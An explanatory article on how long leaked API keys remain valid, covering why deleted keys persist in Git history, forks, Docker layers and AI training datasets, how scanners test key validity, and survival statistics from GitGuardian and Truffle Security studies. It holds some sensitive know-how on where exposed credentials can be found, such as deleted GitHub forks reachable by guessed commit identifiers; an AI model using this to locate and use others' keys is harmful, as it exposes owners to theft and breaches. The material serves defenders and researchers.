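# How long leaked and forgotten API keys remain valid

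## What an API key is and what can end its validity

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to prove it is allowed to use it. An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service meant for other programs rather than people. For example, a shop's website calls a payment company's API to charge a card. The company that runs the service, the *issuer*, generates the key and decides at each request whether to accept it. The owner pastes the key into a program or a settings file, and the program attaches it to every request. Most keys work until somebody cancels them, and often nobody does. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed keys, confirmed that a set of keys was valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026 (Cankurt, 2026, *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026*).

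Anyone with a copy of an API key can usually do whatever the owner allowed the key to do. Anthropic's *Authentication*, the guide to the interface through which programs use that company's Claude models, describes the key as a static secret sent with every request as a "bearer token", meaning that possession is enough to gain access. The issuer's server checks nothing else about the sender unless the owner has switched on an extra restriction, such as a list of permitted network addresses. The original key keeps working after it is copied, so the owner may notice nothing. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers in 2016 found a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in Uber's code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used it to enter Uber's cloud systems and reach the private data of 57 million users.

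A person's account often requires a second factor besides the password, such as a code sent to their phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. A program that runs unattended cannot retrieve a code from a phone, so its key has to be enough on its own. An exposed key can therefore bypass multi-factor authentication altogether, as Morag (2025) points out in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*. Some issuers split the credential in two (AWS pairs an access key ID with a secret access key), but the program needs both halves, and if they are stored in the same file, a leak of that file exposes the full credential.

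A *credential* is any secret that grants access, including API keys, access tokens, database passwords and private keys. A key is *live* while its issuer still accepts it. It is *leaked* once it has appeared where people other than its owner can read it, and *forgotten* if it still works but nobody is keeping track of it. A leaked key isn't always forgotten, since a developer may know about the leak and put off dealing with it. Forgotten keys can also stay unleaked, for example on a private server that no outsider reads for years.

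*Expiry* is an end date, set when the issuer creates the key, after which the key automatically stops working. *Revocation* means cancelling a key so that the service refuses it. *Rotation* means getting a new key, switching the programs to it and revoking the old one.

### Why deleting the file does not cancel the key

The issuer keeps a record of valid keys, and the service refuses a key only when that record changes. Deleting a file that contains the key removes only one copy, and the tools developers use every day are designed to keep others.

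Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, stores every saved version of a project as a *commit*. A developer who removes a key from a file creates a new commit without it, but the old commit stays in the history, where GitGuardian warns that attackers regularly search for "deleted" keys. The developer can rewrite the history, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may survive in colleagues' copies (*clones*), other users' public copies (*forks*), pages that GitHub has cached, and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). One colleague who still has an old clone can put the key back by running two routine commands. Mirrors outside GitHub also copy its public content in real time, according to GitGuardian.

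Deleting a whole repository (a project's folder on GitHub) may not help either. GitHub stores a repository and all its forks as one network, and a commit made anywhere in the network remains reachable as long as one fork exists. An outsider needs the commit's identifier to open it, but GitHub accepts shortened identifiers, which people can guess by trial and error, and a public archive of GitHub activity lists many in full. In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon reports finding 40 valid API keys in deleted forks of three often-forked repositories from one large AI company. The users had apparently forked the code, typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork, presumably thinking that this deleted the key too.

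Container images preserve keys in a similar way. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker, a tool for building images, stores each one as a stack of layers, and each layer records what one build step changed. If one step copies in a settings file containing a key and the next deletes the file, the finished program can no longer access it, but anyone who downloads the image can unpack the earlier layer and read it. Truffle Security's *How Secrets Leak Out of Docker Images* demonstrates this with an AWS key. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) found secrets in 8.5% of the images it analysed, although most were private keys for encryption and logins rather than API keys.

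Copies of a key spread furthest from their source through datasets. People who assemble text for training AI models collect public code, web pages and chat logs, including any keys in them, and others then build new datasets from the old. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Of these, 44% appeared in more than one dataset. One key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation appeared in 1,131 datasets.

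Once the issuer refuses a key, every copy of it is harmless, so the owner doesn't have to track down all 1,131 copies, which no owner could do. GitHub therefore tells owners to revoke or rotate the key first, and adds that this may be enough without rewriting the Git history.

### How a scanner tests whether a key is live

Secret scanning is the automated search of code and files for credentials. Many issuers give their keys a recognisable form (secret keys for the payment company Stripe can begin with "sk_live"), so a scanner can look for the pattern. A match shows only that a string looks like a key. Demir and colleagues searched the landing pages of about ten million websites for the credentials of 14 services and got roughly two million matches, of which 1,748 worked. Most of the others were never keys; one loose pattern for GitHub tokens also caught tracking codes and file fingerprints.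 Of 654 strings in Stripe's distinctive format, only 277 worked. The rest looked exactly like live keys, but somebody had already revoked or rotated them.

To tell valid keys from invalid ones, the scanner has to send the issuer a request with the key attached and read the response. To avoid harm, the scanner's makers pick a request that changes no data and costs the owner nothing. For AWS, the usual choice is GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identifier of the account behind the key. GitHub runs the same kind of test on keys that it finds in its users' code and, according to GitHub's *Validity checks*, typically picks the least intrusive request available, one that returns no personal information.

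A response code of 200, the web's standard signal for success, normally means that the key is live, and 401 means that the service has refused it. Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* describes exceptions from his company's scanner, which handles more than 800 kinds of credential. One service returns 429, "too many requests", when a valid key has used up its allowance, so that code also indicates a live key. Another returns 200 to almost everything, and the tester has to read the text of the reply to learn whether the key is valid. If the request never arrives, or the server fails with a code 500, the test shows nothing about the key. GitHub therefore labels keys as active, inactive or unknown.

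If a service accepts a key, that is strong evidence that the key is valid, but a refusal is weaker evidence that it is dead, because the service may be blocking the tester rather than rejecting the key. Demir and colleagues suspect that Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio blocked their network address during repeated checks. For some organisations, Anthropic's service returns a 401 error for any request sent directly from a web browser, even if the key is valid. A key restricted to certain network addresses would presumably also fail a stranger's test while working normally for its owner. Because these errors all make live keys look dead, counts of live keys tend to be too low.

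A refusal also doesn't show what ended the key's validity. GitLab, another code-hosting company, labels both revoked and expired keys "inactive" in its *Secret Detection Validity Checks*. The test also shows only whether a key works at the moment of testing. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026) describes temporary credentials that get into a container image while it is being built. They still work when the image goes public but have expired by the time a scanner checks them later.

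Pagani and Ivanov note that testing whether a service accepts a key typically cannot confirm who owns the key or everything it permits. Finding this out takes further requests. Demir and colleagues looked up what each of their 119 live GitHub tokens could reach, and found that one opened 3,496 repositories and some opened none. The number of live keys is therefore a poor measure of the damage they could do.

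Some credentials, such as the private key a server uses to prove its identity, have no issuer that can confirm whether they are still valid. To check such keys, Pagani and Ivanov had to scan the internet for machines using the matching public keys. Some testers choose not to check credentials with the issuer because each test leaves an entry in the issuer's logs and can set off a security alert. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) gives this as a reason for scanning without any validity check.

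### The events that end a key's validity

A key with an expiry date stops working automatically once that date has passed. At Anthropic, the person who creates a key chooses its expiry date and cannot change it later. After the key expires, requests that use it fail with a 401 error, and nobody can reactivate it. The creator can also choose "Never", in which case the key stays valid until something else ends its validity.

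The owner can revoke the key. Anthropic lets owners disable a key, which is reversible, or delete it, which is permanent. Disabling is useful when the owner doesn't know which programs still depend on the key, since they can re-enable it if something breaks. Rotation also ends in revocation, but only if the owner completes it. Anthropic instructs owners to create the new key, put it wherever the program reads the old one, confirm that requests succeed, and delete the old key. If the owner stops before the deletion, the program works but the old key remains valid and can easily be forgotten.

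The issuer can also revoke a key without waiting for the owner. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in public repositories, according to its *About evaluating alerts*. When it finds a key there from a company in its partner programme, it alerts that company. The company then decides whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the owner, according to *Secret scanning for partners*.

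A key can also become invalid along with the account it belongs to, depending on what the issuer has tied the key to. At Anthropic, a personal key stops working when its user loses access to the organisation. A service account key, which belongs to an identity set up for a program, stops working when an administrator archives that identity. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to no one in particular and keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or someone disables it, deletes it or archives the workspace (the subdivision of the account in which it was made).

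Finally, an issuer can withdraw a whole type of key, which invalidates every key of that type at once, including forgotten ones. Labeling a type outdated does not invalidate its keys. Anthropic, for example, calls its workspace keys "legacy" and advises customers to replace them, but still accepts them.

Owners are unlikely to revoke a key that nobody is tracking, so a forgotten key without an end date will probably stay valid until the issuer invalidates it or an administrator closes the account for some other reason.

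### One key from issue to last accepted request

Suppose a developer at a small travel company creates a key for a weather service on 3 March 2025 and sets no end date. On 17 June she publishes some of the company's code on GitHub, overlooking the settings file that contains the key. On 1 September a colleague tidies up the repository and deletes the file without noticing the key, which remains valid. On 9 February 2026 the developer discovers the leak because of an unusually large bill. She takes two days to move the app to a new key, then deletes the old one on 11 February at 10:30:00. The weather service runs on many servers, and the deletion takes a few seconds to reach them all. One of them accepts a last request with the old key at 10:30:04.

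| Interval | From | To | Length in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at leak | issue | leak | 106 days |
| Time to discovery | leak | discovery by the owner | 237 days |
| Response time | discovery by the owner | deletion of the key | 2 days |
| Propagation delay | deletion of the key | last accepted request | 4 seconds |
| Exposure | leak | last accepted request | 239 days |

The dates and durations are invented, and the propagation delay varies by issuer. An outsider would see much less of this history. A researcher who found the key in the old commits on 1 December 2025 and tested it would learn that it still worked 167 days after the leak, but not how much longer it would last. A second test on 1 March 2026 would show that the key had stopped working sometime in those three months. With a 30-day expiry, the key would have stopped working on 2 April 2025, eleven weeks before it leaked.

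## The share of leaked keys that still work after a month, a year and four years

Testing thousands of leaked keys twice shows what share stopped working between the tests. Two companies that sell secret scanners have followed fixed groups of leaked keys this way, over periods from five days to about four years. In every group, most of the keys still worked when the company last tested them.

### Keys from 2022, retested in 2025 and 2026

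GitGuardian scans new public commits on GitHub for credentials and, where it can, tests whether they work. In January 2025, it retested the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked. When it retested the same set in January 2026, over 64% still worked, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) explains that the first retest was part of an analysis of more than 115,000 credentials, all valid when the company first found them. Chance shifts a percentage very little in samples of that size. The serious doubts are about which keys got into the sample and what it means when a key is refused.

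At the last test, the surviving keys ranged in age from just over three years, for those leaked in December 2022, to about four years, for those leaked that January. If the leaks were spread evenly over 2022, the average age was about three and a half years. The company describes the surviving keys as exploitable for four years, which is true of the January leaks but too long for the later ones.

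GitGuardian also reports the share of keys from later years that were still valid. The ages below assume that it tested all four groups in January 2026.

| Year of leak | Age at the test | Still live |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to 1 year | 77% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |

Each row of the table is a different group of keys, and the groups behave differently, so the rows don't show how a single group ages. At two to three years old, nearly 70% of the 2022 keys worked, compared with only 66% of the 2023 keys. The share of 2022 keys that worked then fell by almost six percentage points in a year, whereas the last two rows of the table differ by only two. Reading the rows as a single curve would therefore suggest that keys of that age fail about a third as fast as the 2022 keys did.

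One reason for the difference is that developers leak different kinds of keys each year. In a blog post on the 2025 results, GitGuardian reports that cloud credentials rose from just under 10% of the still-valid secrets in 2023 to almost 16% in 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13% to less than 7%. The company also keeps adding detectors for new types of secrets, including 105 in 2025. It concludes that "the problem is getting worse, not better", with more secrets staying valid for longer. The only comparison at equal age shows the opposite (66% for the 2023 keys, nearly 70% for the 2022 keys), but the mix changed so much that a four-point gap is weak evidence either way.

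### The first five days and the first month

In 2023 GitGuardian measured what happens just after a leak, which yearly retests can't show. It tested each newly found key up to 13 times over about five days and emailed the person who had committed it. Of the 644,947 keys that worked at the first test, only 2.6% stopped working within an hour of the email, and 91.6% still worked after five days (GitGuardian, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2024*, 2024).

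The company excluded Google Cloud keys, Google API keys and MongoDB database credentials from this calculation because together they made up half of all observations. Including them would probably have raised the share still valid. The company counted 33,242 revocations within five days that year. If all of those were among the 644,947 keys, about 95% of the full set was still valid after five days.

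The share of keys that still worked after five days varied widely by service. It was 24% for the video game company Riot Games, 58.5% for OpenAI, about two thirds for AWS and 95.5% for the search service Algolia.

The best record of the first month also comes from 2023. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon describes how his company, Truffle Security, collected 10,000 live credentials in 9,399 files from GitHub's public feed of new commits between 28 September and 17 October. Every day for 31 days, the company checked whether the file was still public, whether the key was still in it and whether the key still worked. On the last day, 74% of the keys still worked. Most of the revocations happened in the first three days.

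The word "never" in the title overstates the data, which show only that 74% of the keys still worked after 31 days. Leon also attributes all the revocations to developers, although issuers may have revoked some of the keys.

### Removing a key from view

Leon checked the file and the key separately, to distinguish removal from revocation. After 31 days, 74% of the keys were live, and 63% of the files were still public and still contained a live key. Roughly 11 in every 100 keys therefore worked but no longer appeared in the file, although this is approximate because one percentage counts keys and the other counts files. Developers had taken down only 17% of the files. More than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked.

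Some keys were dead but still visible. If 11 in 100 keys were hidden but live, and these were more than half of all hidden keys, then fewer than 11 in 100 were hidden and dead. About 26 in 100 were dead in total, so at least 15 in 100 were dead but still public. Their owners had disabled them, which is the part that matters, but a study that tracks only visibility would count them as unresolved and the hidden live keys as fixed.

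*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large study of leaked keys on GitHub, measured only how long they stayed visible. Starting in April 2018, the study checked whether each newly found secret was still in the current version of its project, every hour for a day and then once a day. About 6% had disappeared within an hour of discovery, over 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days. The researchers never tried the keys, because even a harmless test might have run up a bill or used up an allowance for the owner. They call a secret "valid" if the string has the right format and looks random, whether or not a service accepts it. Their results therefore don't show how many of the keys worked, either among the 81% still visible or among the 19% that had disappeared.

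Most of those who removed a secret kept the repository and committed a new version without it. Meli and colleagues found that none of them had rewritten the project's history, so the removed keys were still in the old commits.

Years later, developers were still replacing keys in files without revoking them. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, a study of keys found on GitLab and Bitbucket in 2025, reports that somebody had overwritten the file to replace the key in 33% of the repositories with live keys. Somebody had rewritten the repository's history in only 0.9%, and those keys still worked too.

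Keys on websites also tend to stay up for a long time. Demir and colleagues searched nine archived snapshots of the web for the working credentials they had found in their web scan. The credentials had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months, ranging from one to 60. The number still visible fell by 10% in the first month after exposure. The researchers caution that when a key disappears from a page quickly, a developer may have rotated it rather than just hidden it.

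### How fast the surviving keys stop working

The two retests of the 2022 keys allow an estimate of how quickly old leaked keys stop working. Nearly 70% of the keys still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. So at most 6 of every 70 keys that worked in January 2025, or about 8.6%, had stopped working by the second retest.

If the survivors went on failing at that rate, the share left after *t* years would be (64/70)^*t*. It reaches one half when

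*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(64/70) ≈ 7.7 years.

The *half-life* of the surviving keys, the time it takes for half of them to stop working, is at least 7.7 years. Small differences in the unrounded shares change this estimate a lot. If the true shares were 69.5% and 64.5%, the yearly loss would be 7.2% and the half-life 9.3 years. Even with a half-life of 7.7 years, half of the keys that worked in January 2026 would still work in the autumn of 2033, more than ten years after they leaked.

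That projection extends one year's rate of change over nearly eight years. Keys could fail faster if an issuer withdrew an old type of key, disabling thousands at once, or more slowly if owners rotated keys less often as projects aged. The half-life is best read as a measure of how slowly these keys were failing in 2025.

Keys certainly did not stop working at a constant rate from the beginning. In Leon's sample, 26% stopped working within 31 days. If that rate had continued, half the keys would still have worked after 71 days, about 3% after a year, and probably none of the 10,000 after three and a half years. But 64% of the 2022 keys still worked after about that long, and no difference between the samples could plausibly explain so large a gap.

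The rate at which the 2022 keys stopped working also slowed. About 30% had stopped working by January 2025, when they were between two and three years old. Even if they had all been three years old, the average loss would have been about 11% a year, compared with at most 8.6% over the following year.

This fast early drop followed by a slow decline can occur even if keys don't become harder to revoke as they age. Suppose there are two kinds of leaked keys. Some stop working within days because the owner notices the leak or the issuer acts on it. The others are neglected and stop working only when something unrelated happens, such as a routine rotation or the closing of an account. After a few weeks, almost all the keys of the first kind are gone, so the remaining keys stop working at the slower rate of the neglected ones. A forgotten key is by definition neglected, so the slower rate is the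 better guide to how long it will last.

The 2022 keys were about two and a half years old on average at their first retest, when nearly 70% still worked. If 8.6% of the remaining working keys had stopped each year, a rough calculation gives a starting share of about 88%. An early burst that ended 12% of the keys would therefore be enough to produce both retest results. That is not far from the 8.4% that stopped working within five days in GitGuardian's 2023 data.

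However, the model's two assumptions were chosen to match two numbers, so matching them doesn't show that the model is right, and it does worse on newer keys. It predicts that about 84% of the keys leaked in 2025 would still work in January 2026, when they were six months old on average, but GitGuardian found that 77% did. The early losses may continue for months rather than days, or the 2025 keys may include more of the types that owners and issuers revoke quickly.

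### Why the studies do not form a single curve

These results can't be combined into one graph of a leaked key's chances of survival over time. The share of keys still live is 74% after a month and 77% after about six months. The share can't rise within a fixed group unless owners reactivate disabled keys on a large scale, so these figures must come from different populations.

Truffle Security scanned GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025, found more than 22,000 live keys and reported them to users and issuers. Six months later, it found that 80.9% of the keys still worked.

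| Study | Keys | When the clock starts | Time followed | Still live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | leaked in 2023, three types left out | detection of the leak | 5 days | 91.6% |
| Leon | leaked in autumn 2023 | the leak | 31 days | 74% |
| Truffle Security | found in autumn 2025, leaked over 16 years | the scan | 6 months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian | leaked in 2022 | detection of the leak | 2 to 3 years | nearly 70% |
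| GitGuardian | leaked in 2022 | detection of the leak | 3 to 4 years | over 64% |

The mix of key types could account for much of the difference. After five days, 95.5% of Algolia keys still worked, compared with 58.5% of OpenAI keys. At those rates, a sample with equal numbers of each would have 77% still working, and a sample with nine Algolia keys for every OpenAI key would have 92%. The two companies' scanners recognise different key types, so their samples could differ this much even if every owner behaved identically.

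The studies also differed in how long ago the keys had leaked. Those in the 31-day study had only just leaked, so its results include the early burst of revocations. The GitLab and Bitbucket keys had leaked at any time over 16 years, and keys revoked in their first week were already invalid when the scan took place. As expected, the keys that still worked, largely survivors of that early period, did better over the next six months than the fresh leaks.

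The keys Truffle Security reported stopped working faster, though, than the 2022 keys in GitGuardian's retests. They lost 19.1% in six months, equivalent to about 35% in a year, which is four times the 8.6% calculated above. The most likely reason is that Truffle Security had just told users and issuers about the keys, while GitGuardian had emailed developers years before its retests. Truffle Security had no comparison group of keys it didn't report, so the effect of the warnings is a guess.

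In its summary of Verizon's 2025 breach report, GitGuardian cites a median of 94 days to remediate a secret leaked on GitHub and calls this "very much in line" with its own research. But GitGuardian could hardly have found 77% of the 2025 keys still working if half of all leaked keys had stopped working within 94 days. The two figures are compatible if Verizon's 141 cases include only leaks that somebody eventually fixed. The median would then leave out every key that nobody fixed, and those are the majority in the retests.

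One-off scans measure how old the working keys are, not what share of leaked keys still work. The median exposure of 784 days in Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers only keys that still worked and excludes those that had already stopped working.

### Which keys the tests leave out

A company can track whether a key still works only if it has a *checker*, a program that tests the key with its issuer. GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers in the code it scans, and each provider needs its own checker. Private keys and passwords for a company's internal systems have no outside provider that can verify them. GitGuardian says that 46% of critical secrets have no checker.

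That percentage comes from a different set of keys, the open incidents in the accounts of GitGuardian's business customers. GitGuardian gives each secret a risk score from 0 to 100 and calls those scoring 85 or above critical. The percentage therefore doesn't show what share of the public leaks of 2022 was missing from the retests, but it suggests that the share could be large and that it includes important keys.

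Nobody knows whether the untested credentials last longer than the tested ones or stop working sooner. A study by GitGuardian, working with Google, suggests that some stop working much sooner. It matched 4.5% of a million leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. About half of the matched keys, or more than 20,000, had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of those certificates were still valid by September 2025. Website certificates have end dates, unlike most API keys. An internal password with no end date might well last as long as the system it opens.

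In the chart behind the yearly figures, GitGuardian labels every key that no longer works "rotated", but a failed test doesn't show why the key stopped working. Some keys presumably stopped working because their owners quit paying for the service, without ever thinking about the key. The share of leaks that owners deliberately fixed is therefore probably lower than the 36% of 2022 keys that had stopped working by January 2026.

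Headlines and summaries often omit that the percentage counts only keys that worked when GitGuardian first found them. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* leaves this out, as do GitGuardian's own summary pages. The percentage among all the secrets developers leak is lower, because many no longer work when a scanner finds them, including some that an issuer cancelled within seconds.

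GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are low-impact, for example because they open only a test environment. Some owners may have left such keys active on purpose. If the same estimate holds for old public leaks, removing the low-impact keys from the surviving 2022 keys would still leave about 58% of the original group.

### The companies behind the numbers

Both companies make money from the problem they measure. GitGuardian sells a scanner and now also sells tools for managing the accounts and programs that use secrets. In its report, it argues that finding leaks is no longer enough and that companies also need to manage these accounts and programs, then offers a free trial and a demonstration. Its warning against judging secrets by validity alone also favours a product that ranks them by risk. Truffle Security recommends that developers scan their code before publishing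 it and names its own scanner, TruffleHog, as a way to do so.

This interest is easiest to see in the wording. "Never revoked" referred to a period of one month, and "4 years" referred to keys that were between three and four years old. It's harder to see how the interest would distort the counts, since an issuer either accepts a key or refuses it. But the companies choose which types of key to include. The effect of such a choice can be estimated in only one case, the omission of three types from the 2023 figures, which probably made the result look less alarming.

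Outsiders can't repeat the retests without the list of keys, and neither company could safely publish a list of working credentials. The university studies can't confirm the results either, because Meli and colleagues never tried the keys and Demir and colleagues measured how long theirs stayed visible. The two companies compete and use separate scanners, and in every group they followed for a month or longer, between 64% and 81% of the keys still worked at the last test. The true share is therefore unlikely to be small. But both companies benefit from a high number, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent retest would be.

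## The age of leaked keys that still work

Most evidence about old keys comes from one-off scans. A company or university searches a large body of public material, tests every credential it finds and works out how long ago the live ones leaked. Scans in 2026 found working credentials from as far back as 2009. In the largest scan, half of the live credentials had been public for about three years or more.

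### Half a million live credentials on GitHub

In September 2026, Truffle Security published a scan of 224 million public GitHub repositories containing 58 billion files. It used The Stack v3, a copy of public code that others had assembled to train AI models. The copying ended on 7 August 2025. Nearly a year later, on 27 and 28 July 2026, Truffle Security tested each possible credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked.

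Not all of these are API keys. The largest group is 69,041 credentials for Google Cloud service accounts (accounts used by programs), followed by 51,067 MongoDB database logins. Another 33,343 are Google API keys, some of which may be public on purpose. A key that displays a Google map has to be in the web page's code, and it has the same format as a key that can incur charges for using Google's AI models.

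The copy records when each file last changed but not when anyone added a key, so Truffle Security used the date of the last change as the date of the leak. If a key appeared in several places, the company took the earliest date, which reduced 1,103,438 sightings to 543,699 dated credentials.

Editing a file updates its date, so a key saved in 2018 appears to have leaked in 2024 if a developer changed an unrelated setting in the same file that year. Truffle Security argues that people rarely edit settings files after creating them, and that such edits only make its age estimates too low. The estimates could also be too high if the file dates come from Git, which records when a developer saved a change, not when the repository became public. Keys in a project that was private for years would then appear to have leaked long before they did.

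The copy also contains only the current version of each project's main branch, so it omits any key that somebody had replaced in the file, even one that still works. This probably biases the sample towards keys that nobody has noticed, because an owner who replaces a key knows it is there.

Truffle Security gives the median age as 784 days and states that it counted up to the day of the test, but its other figures contradict this and fit a count up to the end of the copying. Counting back 784 days from the test gives a median date in early June 2024, which is too late because 63% of the credentials date from before 29 February 2024. Counting back from the end of the copying gives June 2023, which is consistent with that percentage. The age of the oldest credential also fits the earlier end date. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) dates that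 credential to June 2009 and gives its age as 16.1 years, which puts the end of the count in the summer of 2025.

The published ages therefore seem to leave out the 354 days between the end of the copying and the test. Adding them gives the ages in the last column.

| Live credentials on GitHub | Published age | Age at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest possible | 0 days | 354 days |
| Median | 784 days | 1,138 days (3.1 years) |
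| 90th percentile | 6.3 years | 7.3 years |
| Oldest | 16.1 years | 17.1 years |

The scan counted only credentials that were public by 7 August 2025 and still worked in late July 2026, so it excluded any that stopped working less than 354 days after leaking. Those include the many keys that stop working within days.

The post again overstates its data. It describes 199,843 credentials made public after 29 February 2024, when GitHub began to block recognisable keys by default, as still working "more than two years later". Only those from the first five months had been public that long. The rest had been public for between one and two years.

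The oldest credential is a database login in a web server's settings file. Linuxiac also mentions a file-transfer login and an AWS key from 2009. As on GitHub, some secrets from 2009 still worked on GitLab when Luke Marshall scanned it in October 2025, according to NHIMG, a group that writes about the credentials that programs use.

### AWS keys, dated from their creation

AWS records each key's creation date, and some keys have permission to look it up. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, published in August 2026, used these dates to calculate the ages of 2,903 leaked keys that still worked. The median age was 1,831 days, about five years, and the oldest key was 17.4 years old.

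These ages include the time before the leak. A key that a developer created in 2019 and leaked in 2025 would be seven years old in 2026 but would have been public for only one. Because an old key can leak today, the fact that just 25 of the keys were less than a month old doesn't show that almost none had leaked recently, as Truffle Security infers. The median key dates from August 2021, a year before the first leaks in the study became known, and the study doesn't show how long that key had been public.

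The 2,903 keys are also a small and unusual part of the original sample:

| Step | AWS keys |
|---|---|
| Found in public between August 2022 and August 2026, all working at the time | 64,024 |
| Retested on 10 August 2026 | 10,616 |
| Still working | 9,308 (88%) |
| Still working and able to show their creation date | 2,903 |

Truffle Security retested only the keys for which it had "complete credentials", and it doesn't explain why it lacked them for the other five sixths. The last step is selective too. The company warns that keys with permission to read this kind of account information are disproportionately administrators' keys and keys that AWS has already flagged as leaked. Nobody knows whether the other 6,405 working keys are older or younger.

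Only 398 of the 2,903 keys (13.7%) had a newer key beside them in the same user's account. Truffle Security concludes that owners had never rotated the other 86%. This is nearly true by definition, because a completed rotation disables the old key and the sample contains only working keys. The 398 are probably a mix of unfinished rotations and cases where users wanted two keys for other reasons. A sample of working keys can't show how many leaked AWS keys owners rotated successfully.

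### Keys on web pages

Demir and colleagues dated the 1,748 live credentials from their web scan by looking for them in old copies of the same pages. The copies came from the HTTP Archive, which regularly loads millions of websites and stores everything the browser receives. The researchers searched for the first 15 characters of each credential, enough to recognise it without handling the whole secret, starting with copies from September 2025 and going back up to five years.

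Of the dating methods in these scans, this one comes closest to measuring exposure, because an archived page shows that the key was public on that day. But the dates are coarse, because searching the archive required so much data processing (more than 1.5 million gigabytes) that the researchers checked only nine points in time. A key that appeared soon after one of these points looks younger than it is, and so does a key that was moved from another page of the site. The longest exposure they found, 60 months, was also the limit of their search, so the oldest keys may have been public for longer.

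The credentials had been exposed for an average of 12 months, with a standard deviation of 14 months. Because exposure time cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average usually means that a few very long exposures raised the average. Most of the credentials had probably been on their pages for less than a year.

The researchers take the 10% fall in visible credentials during the first month as a sign that only a few site owners remove keys promptly. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because they traced only credentials that were on a page in September 2025, so none had disappeared by then. Since they traced backwards in time, a 10% fall would seem to mean that a tenth of the credentials had first appeared within the previous month. If so, it measures how many leaks were new and doesn't show how fast owners remove them.

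Credentials on web pages were younger than those in GitHub repositories. The web scan could include keys that had leaked a day earlier, while the GitHub scan could not. Part of the reason may also be that companies rebuild their websites every few years, which can remove old keys, whereas an abandoned repository can stay online untouched.

Ages also differed between services by more than chance could explain. Keys for the workplace chat service Slack and the link shortener Bitly had been exposed longest, and those for AWS and Microsoft's Azure cloud for less time. OpenAI keys were young too, but Demir and colleagues point out that the company's service took off only in late 2022. Similarly, according to Linuxiac, the GitHub scan found 31,374 working keys for Google's Gemini models, with a median leak date of February 2025, about 17 months before the test. That age reflects how new Gemini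 is, not how quickly people revoke its keys.

### Live keys with few dates or none

*Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a GitGuardian study of GitHub App private keys, which never expire. A GitHub App is a program with its own permissions to read or change repositories, and it uses a private key to prove its identity. GitGuardian took more than 500,000 private keys from its collection of public leaks and picked out 4,802 that appeared in connection with GitHub and near an App's ID number. Of these, 474 still worked, and they belonged to 440 Apps.

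About 59% of those Apps had only one installation. GitGuardian takes this as a sign that they were internal or one-off tools, which are easy to forget. One key, for a software-testing tool called Crusher.dev, leaked in 2020 and still works, although nobody has maintained the project for three years.

Another of the keys is a rare case with dates for both the start and end of its exposure. It belonged to an App connected with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and leaked in April 2025. GitGuardian reported it on 4 September 2026, and it had stopped working by 18 September, after about 17 months in public. The report presumably led to the revocation. Without the report, the exposure would have lasted longer by an unknown amount, and the remaining exposure is likewise unknown for every key that a scan finds still working.

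Ayrey found 221,303 live credentials in Hugging Face datasets, but their ages are unknown. Many of the datasets are copies of copies, so a file's date may show only when somebody last repackaged it. A key must be at least as old as the first dataset it appears in, but it could be much older.

Ayrey's total can't be added to the 543,699 from GitHub either, because some keys are probably in both counts. Of his credentials, 51,571 appear in The Stack and its offshoots, the family of datasets from which Truffle Security later took its copy of GitHub. Both totals are also too low, because Ayrey's scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of the 815,000 dataset repositories and the GitHub scan left out the projects' histories.

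### Why a typical leaked key doesn't last as long as these did

The scans include only keys that nobody has revoked yet, so a median age of three or five years isn't a measure of how long a leaked key usually lasts.

Suppose that 100 keys leak every year. Owners and issuers revoke 90 of them within a day, and the other 10 work for exactly ten years. The typical leaked key therefore lasts less than a day. A scan for live keys would find the 10 long-lived keys from each of the past ten years, 100 in all. It would usually find none of the short-lived keys, because one leaks only about every four days and is revoked within a day. The median age of the keys in the scan would be five years.

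Although 90% of the leaked keys were short-lived, nearly all of those still live are long-lived. A key that works for ten years is 3,650 times as likely to be live on the day of a scan as one that works for a day. Statisticians call this *length-biased sampling*. It also affects surveys of the patients in a hospital on a given day, which include a far larger share of long stays than the admissions records do.

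For the keys that the scan does find, however, age understates the total lifetime, because those keys still work. In the example, they have a median age of five years, but all of them will stay valid for ten. The age of live keys therefore overestimates how long leaked keys in general remain valid and underestimates how long neglected ones do.

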